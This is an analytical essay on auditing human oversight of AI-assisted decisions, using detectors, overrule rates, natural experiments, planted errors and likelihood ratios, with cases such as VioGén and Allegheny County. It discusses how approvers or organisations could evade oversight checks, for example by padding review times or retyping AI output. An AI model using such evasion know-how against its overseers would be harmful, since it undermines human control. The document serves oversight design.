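If the detector flags 18.8% of the memos, the estimated share of AI-written memos is (18.8 − 1) / (90 − 1) = 20%. The inspector needs to know how many flags are likely to be wrong, but not which ones. If the 10,000 memos were a random sample from a larger archive, chance would move the estimate by about one percentage point in either direction. With a sample of 300 memos from one manager, chance would move it by about five points.

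Mistakes about the detector's error rates distort the estimate more than chance does. In this example, a false positive rate of 3% would put the share at 18%, close to the original estimate. But the estimate is more sensitive to such mistakes when AI use is rare. If the detector flags 2.8% of memos, a false positive rate of 1% gives a share of 2%, while a rate of 2% gives 0.9%, less than half as much.

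In a 2024 study of peer reviews at AI conferences, Liang and colleagues estimated what share of the whole collection was AI-written, rather than classifying individual reviews. They compared word frequencies in reviews known to be human with those in AI-written ones, then calculated which mixture of the two best matched the collection. An inspector could do a simpler version by counting certain words in letters from before and after the council installed its AI. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), "notably" was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times. Finding "notably" in one letter shows nothing, because people use the word too, but a sudden jump across thousands of letters would be hard to explain without AI unless the office had also changed its templates.

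Researchers now routinely estimate how much of an entire collection is AI-written, but they don't always correct for detection errors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) sampled web pages from 2019 to 2026, corrected for both missed AI text and false flags, and used pages from before 2022 as a check. It lists several similar estimates, including one by the Pew Research Center, that corrected for neither kind of error. Financial researchers ran the detector Pangram on every report by a set of investment analysts for *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026). They chose Pangram for its low false positive rate, because wrongly labelling a human report would have harmed their analysis more than missing an AI one.

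An estimate of the share of AI-written text in an archive is most useful for checking an organisation's general claims. If a corrected estimate showed that AI had written a fifth of Canadian visa officers' notes, an inspector could conclude that the immigration department's ban on generative AI in their decisions was not working as described, without accusing a particular officer. The inspector could also compare offices, or the months before and after a new tool arrived, to decide which files to open.

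### The writer and the decider

Even a perfect detector would identify only whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and either could have made the decision behind it. In August 2026 Pangram classified an opinion article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller in the *Wall Street Journal* as entirely AI-generated. Rajendhran and colleagues quote his reply, "Of course I used AI", and the defence by the newspaper's opinion editor that nobody could doubt the article was his genuine opinion. Pangram seems to have been right that AI wrote the article, though the opinion may well have been Druckenmiller's own.

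Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens to judge whether the ideas in a document came from a person or an AI. It first reduces the document to an outline of its claims and events, which removes most of the original wording, and then assesses the outline. When AI models wrote documents from prompts that gave only a topic, IdeaLens flagged 95% of them. When the prompts contained a person's full outline, it flagged 7%, while Pangram still flagged 92%. To test the opposite case, 17 computer scientists wrote 50 stories from AI-generated outlines. IdeaLens flagged 68% of the stories and Pangram 8%. Desai and colleagues found that general-purpose models varied widely in how well they recognised AI ideas in human prose. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised 98% of them, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon recognised only 30%.

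IdeaLens is impressive, but an inspector could not use it to establish whether a manager or an AI refused the tenant's grant. A refusal contains few ideas, and most of them come from the file, so an AI and a careful manager would both mention the £9,000. IdeaLens is also weaker on short texts, and its developers say nobody should treat its predictions as conclusive. More fundamentally, a manager who weighs the case and accepts the AI's idea has still made the decision, like a company director who considers an adviser's plan and then signs it.

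AI authorship is informative if the inspector knows when the text was written. Suppose the council's records show that an AI had written a complete refusal letter by 9:12, before anyone had opened the tenant's case or made a note about it. The usual innocent explanation for AI-written reasons is that the manager decided first and then dictated the letter, but that cannot have happened here. She may still have weighed the case properly that afternoon. However, the inspector knows that she had a finished decision in front of her, and can look for signs that she was prepared to change it. A note of her own reasons from before 9:12 would make the innocent explanation possible again.

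Detecting AI-written text also matters when the text is supposed to be a person's own thinking. Suppose a strict agreement requires approvers to record their own view before they see the AI's. If an AI wrote those first views, the approvers have evaded the requirement, whoever made the final decision. These notes are likely to be only a sentence or two long, and detectors are least reliable on short texts, so the inspector would have to estimate the AI-written share across hundreds of notes. The agreement could help by requiring approvers to type their notes in software that records keystrokes, though a determined approver could still retype an AI's answer.

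## How often people overrule the AI, and whether they catch its errors

What the manager does when the AI gets a case wrong is better evidence of which of them refused the grant than the finished letter, which reveals little. Most organisations can at least calculate an *overrule rate*, the share of AI recommendations that the approver changes or rejects, if their software stores both the recommendation and the outcome. Edits to a draft letter count only if they change the outcome. As with unedited letters, a rate near zero can mean either that the approver accepts recommendations without checking them or that the AI rarely makes a mistake.

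### Spanish police and a 95% agreement rate

Police in most of Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. When a woman reports him, an officer marks on a questionnaire whether each warning sign, such as a death threat or the use of a weapon, is present. A formula turns the answers into one of five risk levels, which determines how closely the police protect her. The formula has been a weighted sum, so VioGén has not been AI in the usual sense, but officers can defer to a formula as they can to a language model.

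The EDPS reports that officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases, and it questions whether they were exercising their own judgement. The figure comes from Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), which took it from a 2014 study. It therefore predates both the questionnaire that police adopted in 2019 and VioGén-2, the replacement that took effect on 30 June 2025 under the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). The New York Times also found that officers accepted the scores about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), though this may be the same figure.

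The figure is hard to interpret even for its own time. According to Eticas, officers could raise a risk level but not lower it. An officer who thought the formula's rating was too high had to accept it and would be recorded as agreeing. She also filled in the questionnaire herself, so she could influence the level through her answers without overruling it. The figure is also a percentage of cases, although Eticas writes at one point that 95% of officers left the rating alone. Perhaps every officer raised one rating in twenty, or perhaps one officer in ten raised half of hers and the others raised none.

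The formula's accuracy gives some reason to suspect that officers deferred to it too much. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) cites a study by VioGén's own team that put its "area under the curve" between 0.658 and 0.8. This is the probability that the formula gives a higher score to a case that led to further violence than to one that did not, and random guessing would achieve 0.5. Since the formula got between 20% and 34% of these comparisons wrong, officers who formed their own view would probably have disagreed with it more than one time in twenty. But they may have had no better way to predict violence. Eticas also cites a report that officers relied on the ratings more when the pandemic added to their workload. If that is right, some of the agreement came from a lack of time rather than from the formula's accuracy.

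An inspector would learn more from cases in which a careful officer had an obvious reason to disagree with the formula. In 2018 a woman in Castellón reported threats from her husband, and the police rated the risk as low. She had recordings in which he said "We will all end up dead and me in jail". Seven months later he killed their two daughters. AlgorithmWatch does not say whether the officer heard the recordings, and one case cannot show how officers usually worked. But an inspector could find every case in which the formula gave a low rating despite an explicit death threat, and count how often officers raised the rating.

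People agree with human advisers about as often as they agree with an AI. In the humanities grants case, McMahon records Adam Wolfson's testimony that the agency's chairs had accepted its advisory council's recommendations on new grants "more than 90 percent of the time". Expert panels, staff and the council had assessed each proposal before it reached the chair, and Wolfson said that chairs trusted this process. His figure is an estimate from memory, but it gives a rough baseline. If an approver accepts nine in ten well-vetted recommendations from people, a similar rate for an AI does not show that the AI is making the decisions.

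A low overrule rate can also mean that staff were not free to disagree. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were allowed to change someone's group, but some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above, according to the EDPS. An inspector who finds such a ban does not need statistics to conclude that the approvers lacked the power to decide.

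### Two teams with the same overrule rate

Suppose two teams at the council each review 1,000 recommendations from the same AI, and 50 in each set are wrong. Each team overrules 40, a rate of 4%.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overruled | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Wrong recommendations overruled | 35 of 50 (70%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| Sound recommendations overruled | 5 of 950 (0.5%) | 38 of 950 (4%) |
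| Wrong outcomes after review | 20 | 86 |

Team A is 133 times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a sound one. Team B overrules both equally often, as it would if it chose cases at random. If the only possible outcomes are award and refusal, Team B leaves 86 tenants with the wrong one, because it misses 48 of the AI's errors and adds 38 of its own. If it had approved every recommendation, only 50 tenants would have had the wrong outcome.

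A management target can easily produce results like Team B's. If the council tells managers to overrule at least 4% of recommendations to show that they are paying attention, a manager in a hurry can meet the target by overruling every twenty-fifth recommendation. But Team B's managers might have studied every file and judged it badly, in which case they did make the decisions. To tell which happened, the inspector can check the 38 sound recommendations they overruled. Notes that discuss the tenants' documents suggest that somebody weighed the cases. If most of the overrules fall on the last afternoon of the month, just before the council checks the target, the managers probably didn't weigh the cases.

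To fill in the table, someone has to determine which recommendations were wrong. Ideally, experienced staff would do this without seeing the AI's advice or the outcome. They can distinguish Team A from Team B by reviewing only the 80 overruled cases out of 2,000, because 35 of Team A's 40 overrules corrected an error, compared with 2 of Team B's 40. But reviewing only overruled cases would not expose a Team C that correctly overruled one recommendation and missed the other 49 errors.

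The inspector also needs a random sample of approvals to see whether the teams catch the AI's errors. About 1.6% of Team A's approvals and 5% of Team B's are wrong. In a sample of 100 from each team, she would expect one or two errors from Team A and five from Team B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 300 from each, she would expect about five and fifteen, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

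### Tests that the records already contain

Rereading files is slow, and checkers may disagree about the right answer. But sometimes an AI's advice changes for reasons unrelated to the applicants, and the records show how the approvers responded. Researchers call this a *natural experiment*.

When the council switched to a new version of its AI that recommended more refusals, the managers refused more tenants too, but they may have found its advice convincing. To check, the inspector can run the old version on the new applications. Suppose the new version recommends refusing 150 tenants whom the old version recommends accepting. She gives these files to experienced staff without showing them the AI's advice, and they refuse 60. If the managers refused 147, they were almost certainly following the AI, but if they refused about 60, and mostly the same tenants as the staff did, they were making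 up their own minds.

The number of high-risk ratings almost doubled after VioGén's formula changed in March 2019, the psychologist in charge of it told AlgorithmWatch. Officers could not lower a level, so a stricter formula would have increased the final ratings whether or not they agreed with it. An inspector would learn more by counting the ratings that officers raised by hand. If officers had been correcting the old formula's underestimates, they should have had fewer to correct after the change.

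Suppose the council's AI is down for three days and the managers decide 120 cases without its advice. If they normally refuse 35% of tenants but refuse only 20% during the outage, the AI was probably affecting the outcomes. A smaller difference would mean little, because with only 120 cases, chance could move the rate by eight or nine points in either direction. The inspector should also compare approval times, because a manager who takes fifteen minutes over a case without the AI and forty seconds with it is not doing the same work both times. She should check what happened to the difficult cases, as staff may have put them aside until the system came back.

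If an AI uses a cut-off score, ordinary records can show how much its recommendations affect decisions. Suppose the AI scores each tenant's application from 0 to 100 and recommends refusal at 60 or above. Tenants who score 59 and 60 are almost alike. If managers refuse 25% of tenants who score 58 or 59 but 90% of those who score 60 or 61, most of the difference must come from the recommendation. The comparison fails if staff can adjust the answers behind the score, because a manager who wanted to refuse someone might have raised a 59 to 60.

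An older version of VioGén rated scores up to 21.886 as low risk and scores just above that as medium. An officer who formed her own view would probably raise many ratings just below the cutoff and few far below it, because a second opinion is most likely to differ in a close case. If she raised both equally rarely, she was probably not reassessing the risk. Police had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments with VioGén by January 2025, according to the Ministerio del Interior, so if the scores still exist, there should be enough to run this test for individual police stations.

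### A faulty risk score in Allegheny County

A software fault created a natural experiment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that uses public records about a family to estimate, on a scale of 1 to 20, the risk that a child will be taken into care or become the subject of another report. If the score for being taken into care is 18 or more, the screen labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

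After the launch, a fault in the database queries returned zeros for some of the information, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what the staff did. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the law required staff to investigate.

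The tool did influence decisions. Staff investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, probably because the county investigates as many as it can afford, but they chose different reports once they had the tool. They investigated 71% of the reports that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%. An inspector who looked only at the overall rate would have concluded that the tool made no difference.

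| What staff saw | Which cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory label | All | 66% |
| Mandatory label | Those labelled by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Score was too low | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Score was correct or too high | about 30% |

The staff were about twice as likely to investigate a family with a score of 11 to 15 when the tool had underestimated the risk, although the screen didn't show that the score was wrong. If they had just followed the screen, the two rows in each pair would have been about equal. Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, they investigated roughly the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of going into care was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

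They seem to have been right to worry. Of the families they investigated with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers later provided services to more than half of those whose score was too low, but to only 15% of the rest.

This is good evidence that people were making decisions, because their choices followed facts that the tool had missed. But most of the errors were small, and the recalculated scores may include information that arrived after the call, since officials update records as a case develops. If an investigation added information that raised a family's recalculated score, the original score would look too low, and the staff who chose to investigate would look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such updates affected the scores less than the fault did.

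The hotline staff also had advantages that many approvers lack. They had the details of the call, could look up the original records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who started after the tool was introduced would do as well. An inspector with personnel records could check by comparing the two groups. The answer would matter a great deal to an agreement meant to last for decades.

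People sometimes correct one kind of error more than another. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human mistakes. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite Alex Albright's (2019) research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overruled low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. A pattern like Kentucky's is evidence that people were influencing the outcomes, even if it reflects badly on their judgement.

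### Planted errors

An organisation can plant errors to test whether people catch them, without waiting for a real one. Software called Threat Image Projection does something similar for security staff who screen bags by X-ray. It inserts realistic but fictional threats into their images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows them whether they noticed, as the EDPS describes. Its main purpose is to keep staff alert, but an inspector could also use the results to see how often each person catches a threat.

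In the council's version, the AI might report undeclared savings of £9,000 when the file contains the sister's letter about a loan. If the manager approves the refusal, the software has to stop it before it reaches the tenant. Some of the planted errors should be mistaken awards, because a manager who checks refusals carefully may approve every award without checking it. Psychologists distinguish between acting on bad advice and failing to act because a system raised no alarm. The inspector also needs to know how the manager handled sound recommendations, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

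A few planted errors can be enough to show that a manager is approving decisions without checking them. If a manager who was checking had a 70% chance of catching each error, independently of the others, the chance of her missing five in a row would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Measuring her catch rate precisely takes many more errors. If she catches 14 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Pooling results across an office gives a more precise figure, but it may not describe any particular manager.

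The test may also overstate how well the manager catches errors. The EDPS points out that people become less vigilant when errors are rare. If the real AI is wrong once in 500 cases and the test includes an error in every tenth, she will soon learn to expect them. Immediate feedback has a similar effect, because seeing a system fail during training can make people less inclined to trust it too much. That is good for tenants, but it means the test changes the behavior it measures. The most informative results come from the first few weeks, before anyone has noticed the test. If ordinary logs show that her approval times doubled in the month of the inspection, her performance that month is poor evidence of how she worked during the rest of the year.

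An organisation with something to hide could plant absurd errors that anyone would notice, or warn its staff. The inspector should therefore choose the errors herself, ideally by reusing mistakes the AI has really made. Sometimes she will not need to plant any. In the humanities grants case, ChatGPT made many mistakes that the reviewers could have rejected, but nobody could name one that they had rejected.

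### Experiments with professionals

Researchers have run similar tests to study *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment summarised by the EDPS, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with an AI's suggested rating beside each one. The radiologists, including experienced ones, were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. An inspector therefore can't assume that well-qualified approvers catch errors, although their qualifications help to show that they had the capacity to decide.

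The EDPS also describes a 2021 experiment in which Jacobs and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressant treatments for patients described on paper. The clinicians' accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. So if the council's AI normally gives a paragraph of reasons, a planted error without one would be unrealistic and perhaps too easy to catch.

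Neither experiment shows that the AI was making the decisions. Lower accuracy shows that the advice influenced some people, as a colleague's mistaken opinion might. To estimate how many people accepted the advice unchanged, a researcher would need to compare the answers people give after wrong advice with the answers they give without advice. Suppose 80% of doctors choose the right treatment unaided, and 60% do so when the AI recommends a wrong one. The advice changes about one answer in five, but most of the doctors resist it.

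Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger study, with 1,400 professionals in field experiments on hiring and lending. Some received no recommendations, and others received them either from an AI system designed to reduce bias or from one that was not. The EDPS reports that the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and that they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

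These professionals resemble Team B on fairness, since the fairness of the advice did not affect whether they followed it. But someone who rejects a recommendation because it would cost her employer money is applying her own criterion, which suggests that she is making the decision herself. An inspector who scores approvers only on the kind of error the inspector cares about may mistake different priorities for a lack of thought.

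### Checklists and performance tests

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people should be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check this. An auditor could use a checklist that covers, for example, whether somebody has told the staff about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. Or researchers could observe the staff at work for a set period and measure whether they detect and correct wrong outputs.

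A checklist is quick and cheap, but ineffective oversight may still pass it. A performance test provides direct evidence of whether oversight works, but it requires people who can design and interpret such studies. Its results may not apply to another office, and it is unclear how often to repeat it after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running a test when the checklist result is unclear.

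This order has a drawback for an inspector. The council manager with full authority, good training and enough time would pass the checklist even if she never used her own judgment, because it covers only her capacity to decide. The records are a better basis for choosing which offices to test. If an office's outcomes change with each new version of the AI, it should face a performance test even if all its training certificates are in order.

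Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation could defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best one possible. An agreement could prevent this by setting a pass mark in advance. A fixed mark, such as catching 80% of planted errors, would be too strict if the errors were subtle and too lenient if they were obvious. It would be fairer to have experienced staff review the same cases without the AI and with plenty of time, and to require the approvers to catch most of the errors that those staff caught.

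All these tests depend on knowing what counts as an error, and people may disagree about that. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once. In the hardship cases, an inspector can avoid much of this difficulty by testing only for errors of fact, such as a loan described as savings, or by counting a recommendation as wrong only when two checkers independently reject it.

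Later events can be misleading about whether the formula's rating was right. Suppose a Spanish officer raises a woman's risk rating, the police guard her, and her husband stays away. The records will show no further violence, as if the formula's lower rating had been right. If the officer leaves the rating low and nobody reports the next attack, the records will again seem to support the formula.

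### When the approver is right to defer

All of these measures are hardest to use when the AI is better at the job than the person who checks it. Suppose the AI gives the right answer in 99% of cases and the manager, working alone, in 90%. If their mistakes are unrelated and the only outcomes are award and refusal, they will disagree in 10.8% of cases, and the AI will be right in 92% of those disagreements. A manager who wants tenants to get the right result should therefore accept the AI's recommendation unless she has a particular reason not to. She will overrule very few recommendations and catch few of the AI's errors, even if she reads every file.

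On these figures alone, an inspector could not distinguish this manager from one who reads nothing. The inspector could tell them apart if the manager recorded her own view before seeing the AI's. The two views should differ in about 108 of 1,000 cases, and the inspector can examine what the manager did in each. She may have gone back to the bank statements or phoned the sister before accepting that the AI was right, or overruled it because she had information the AI lacked. If she switched to the AI's answer within seconds all 108 times, her first views did not affect the decisions.

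Planted errors can help too, if they are mistakes that nobody would reasonably accept on the AI's word. A manager may have good reason to trust the AI's estimate of how much hardship a tenant faces, but that doesn't justify approving a refusal based on another tenant's bank statement. If she misses several errors of that kind, she most likely did not look, because general trust in the AI would not explain missing them.

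A manager who considers the evidence and then defers to the AI would still pass the test proposed earlier for an agreement. But if the parties wanted to preserve people's influence over outcomes, and the AI prevailed in all 108 disagreements, that record would show that she had no influence, even if she was wise to defer every time.

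## Weighing the evidence and reaching a finding

Suppose the inspector has found three signs that the council manager did not weigh the hardship case. The manager approved the refusal in less than the minimum reading time, the log has no record of her opening the attachments, and a detector classifies the reasons as AI-written. Each sign could have an innocent explanation. The inspector must decide how much the signs prove together and how sure she needs to be before accusing anyone.

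### Combining signs with likelihood ratios

A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a piece of evidence if the sign-off was nominal, divided by its probability if the sign-off was genuine. If 60% of nominal sign-offs fall below the minimum reading time but only 10% of genuine ones do, an approval below that time has a likelihood ratio of 6. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless, and a ratio below 1 favours the manager.

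The inspector starts with a *prior*, her estimate before she looks at this file. She converts it into odds by dividing the probability that the sign-off was nominal by the probability that it was genuine, then multiplies by each ratio:

odds after = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ratio₃

A prior of 20% gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. All the numbers here are illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured these ratios for people who approve AI recommendations.

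| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability that the sign-off was nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Approval below the minimum reading time | 6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Attachments unopened | 3 | 4.5 | 82% |
| AI-written reasons | 1.5 | 6.75 | 87% |

The final figure is too high. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent of each other, both among nominal sign-offs and among genuine ones. A manager who approves a case after thirteen seconds has hardly any time to open attachments, so the second sign adds little to the first. If the inspector counts them as one fact, the odds are 0.25 × 6 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is a probability of 69%. The chance that she is wrongly accusing the manager rises from about one in eight to nearly one in three.

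She could also keep the second sign but correct its ratio by checking how common unopened attachments are among short approvals only. If 98% of short nominal sign-offs and 90% of short genuine ones have unopened attachments, the ratio is about 1.1 instead of 3, and the probability rises only from 69% to 71%.

Double counting is probably the most common error, because a single act leaves many traces. A manager who clicks "approve" without looking produces a short approval time, unopened documents, an unedited draft, an empty comment box and one more case of agreement with the AI. The software stores these in different places, so they look like five findings. To check for this, the inspector can ask whether one innocent explanation would account for two signs. If the manager read a printout on the train, that explains both the short time and the unopened documents. It does not explain why the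 refusal does not address the sister's letter about the loan, so the inspector can count that separately.

The same mistake can enter through the prior. If the inspector chose this manager because her approvals were unusually fast, and set a high prior for that reason, then counting the approval times as evidence uses them twice. Even with the two signs counted properly, the result depends heavily on the prior. A prior of 5% gives a probability of 32%, and a prior of 50% gives 90%. The inspector should base the prior on evidence from outside the file, such as how the office did on planted errors, and show the result for a range of priors.

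An inspector who collects only suspicious signs will never multiply the odds by a number below 1, so her estimate can't fall. Suppose she then finds the record of the manager's phone call to the sister, and the letter relies on what the sister said. If such evidence is twenty times as common when the approver considered the case as when he didn't, its ratio is 0.05, and the probability that he didn't consider it falls from 69% to 10%.

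Since the ratios are guesses, nobody should report the result to the nearest percentage point. The calculation is useful mainly because the inspector has to write down her assumptions, so the manager can dispute any that seem wrong.

### What each sign can prove alone

The table ranks the signs from strongest to weakest. The order is a judgement based on the evidence in the earlier sections, and it could differ in a particular case.

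| Sign | What it shows | Innocent explanation | Check that separates the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the time in which the approver treats the decision as someone else's | She did not have the final say | She was being polite, or someone was bluffing | What happened when she disagreed |
| Several obvious planted errors missed | She was not checking the files | The errors were harder to spot than they looked | Whether experienced staff catch the same errors |
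| Outcomes change with the AI's advice although the applicants are no different | The advice determines many outcomes | The new advice was more convincing | Blind review of the cases where the advice changed |
| Reasons that contradict the file | Nobody compared the reasons with the file | Somebody mixed up two files, or misread one | Whether it keeps happening |
| Approval below the minimum reading time | She did not read the material on screen in that session | She read it earlier or on paper | Earlier visits, printing records, and the number of cases that day |
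| Documents unopened | Her account did not open them | She used a printout or a forwarded copy | Whether the unopened files are mostly cases with one kind of AI recommendation |
| Overrule rate near zero | She rarely changes an outcome | The AI is rarely wrong | The error rate in a random sample of her approvals |
| Identical reasons | Somebody reused the text | The cases were alike, or the wording was compulsory | Whether the files behind matching letters differ |
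| Draft signed without edits | She accepted the wording | The draft was good | The share of drafts that need correction |
| AI-written reasons | An AI chose the words | She decided first and had the AI write the letter | Notes or instructions from before the draft |

AI-written text comes last because, however accurate the detector, it shows only who wrote the reasons.

The first sign shows that the approver did not make the decision, but not whether an AI or another person did. In the humanities grants case, other people made it.

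Publishing such a list encourages organisations to comply in form only, for example by keeping every case open for four minutes. Approval times, edit counts, overrule rates and varied wording then lose the most value as evidence, because an office can produce them with little effort. The tests that lose the least are planted errors that the inspector chose herself and checks on how outcomes respond to a change in the AI's advice. To do well on these, approvers have to catch mistakes and disagree for good reasons, which takes nearly as much work as deciding.

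### One decision, one approver or a whole process

A tenant who appeals needs a finding about the decision to refuse him, an employer considering discipline needs one about a particular manager, and the parties to an agreement mostly need to know how a whole office works. The inspector should decide which of these she is investigating before she starts, because the two strongest kinds of behavioural evidence, responses to planted errors and to changed advice, reveal little about any single case.

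Mistakes in the inspector's assumptions also tend to affect findings about patterns less than findings about single cases. Suppose half of a manager's 600 approvals fall below the minimum reading time. If that happens in 60% of nominal sign-offs and 10% of genuine ones, the share of her approvals that were nominal is (50 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 80%. If the inspector underestimated how often she reads on paper, and 20% of genuine approvals are short, the share falls only to 75%. For the single hardship case, the same correction halves the likelihood ratio of a short approval from 6 to 3, and the probability drops from 69% to 53%.

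The pattern can then strengthen the case against an individual decision. On the original figures, 480 of the 600 approvals were nominal, and 288 of those were short. Only 12 of the 120 genuine approvals were short, so 96% of the manager's 300 short approvals were nominal. But if the inspector finds that all 300 were nominal, she will be wrong about 12 of them, and she can't tell which 12 from the approval log. A tenant with no other evidence would be relying entirely on how the manager handled other people's applications. That may be enough reason to have somebody decide his application again, but it seems too little to establish that the manager ignored him.

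Sometimes the design of a process shows who made every decision in it. If a recruitment tool rejects everyone below a cut-off and no staff can access those applications, one software setting shows who decided thousands of rejections.

A finding about an office does not apply to everyone who works there, as the gap between the fastest and slowest judges in Utah suggests. To name individuals, the inspector needs enough files from each of them.

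She will rarely have time to examine every file closely, so she has to take a sample. To estimate what share of decisions were nominal, she needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

files, where p is the share she expects and m is the margin of error she will accept. The 1.96 gives a range that should contain the true share 95% of the time. If she expects about 20% and wants to be within five percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05², or about 246 files. The size of the archive hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample, so 246 files serve almost as well for 500,000 decisions as for 5,000. Separate findings of the same precision about ten managers would take nearly 2,500.

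The inspector should draw the sample herself, at random, from a complete list of outcomes that includes the people whom software rejected before any approver saw them. She may also want to read the fastest approvals, but she has to keep the files she picks this way out of the estimate. The five-point margin covers only random sampling error. A larger sample won't correct mistakes in how she judges the files, so a second inspector should judge some of the same files without seeing her conclusions.

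### How sure the inspector must be

An inspector can accuse an honest approver or miss a real violation, and the right standard of proof depends on how bad each mistake would be. If a false accusation costs F and a missed violation costs M, accusing does less harm on average when the probability of a violation exceeds

F / (F + M)

If a false accusation is four times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold is 80%. The double-counted figure of 87% would then be high enough for a finding against the manager, but the corrected 69% would not. For a decision to start a military operation, the parties might think a missed violation is twice as bad as a false accusation, which would lower the threshold to 33%.

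People will disagree about how harmful false accusations and missed violations are. A false accusation can end an official's career. Under an agreement between states, it can also convince an honest party that complying won't protect it from accusation, so it stops complying. A missed violation may leave a tenant without money he was due. Under an agreement between states, it also leaves the other parties bearing the burden of a rule that one of them ignores, which creates the competitive pressure that makes such rules hard to keep.

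The probability of breach needed to justify an action can depend on the action. An honest office can answer a request for more records in an afternoon, so a probability of one in four could justify the request. A public finding of breach should require a much higher probability.

The accuser normally carries the burden of proof. This works badly when the other side controls the evidence, because a guilty organisation does better by deleting its logs than by keeping them. An agreement can partly solve this by making it a breach not to keep a required log, which the inspector can prove without showing who or what made the decision.

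It is harder to say what the gap proves about the decisions themselves. A failing server might lose 3% of logs across all kinds of cases, and that would prove very little. But if 3% of the logs for awards and 40% of the logs for refusals are missing, a failing server is not a good explanation. It then seems fair to presume that people did not consider the refusals, unless the organisation can show otherwise with notes, phone records or witnesses.

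Any such presumption could be unfair to honest organisations, because they lose records too. Some audit logs are kept for only 180 days, and a fault in Microsoft's logging left customers with incomplete records of what its AI assistant had read. The presumption should therefore apply only to records listed in advance in the agreement, and the organisation should have a real chance to rebut it.

### Graded findings

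A finding of "yes" or "no" leaves out much of what the inspector has learned. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave a more useful answer in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic makes the Claude models, and METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR doubted the report's conclusion about Anthropic's early warning threshold, because it thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed it.

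An inspector needs to grade separately how far the AI made the decision and how confident she is in that finding. She might report strong evidence that the managers did not consider 15% to 25% of refusals, and add that she cannot tell whether this tenant's refusal was one of them. She must be able to answer "undetermined", and that answer should not count as clearance. Grading may lead the parties to argue over whether "probable" should have been "plausible", but they can limit such disputes by agreeing beforehand which grade leads to which response.

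Other people also need to check the finding, which is difficult when the files are confidential. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who accepted that the redactions make the work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster.

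An inspector who reads tenants' bank statements or military orders will face similar limits on what she can disclose. A list of what she had to withhold, and of the conclusions that depend on it, shows readers which parts of her work they are taking on trust, though it doesn't let them verify the work.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic has used its internal records to build a graded measure of delegation to AI. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) presents an index of how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which had divided AI R&D into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

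Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels. At AL0, no AI is involved. At AL3, the AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, work out what to do, build and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

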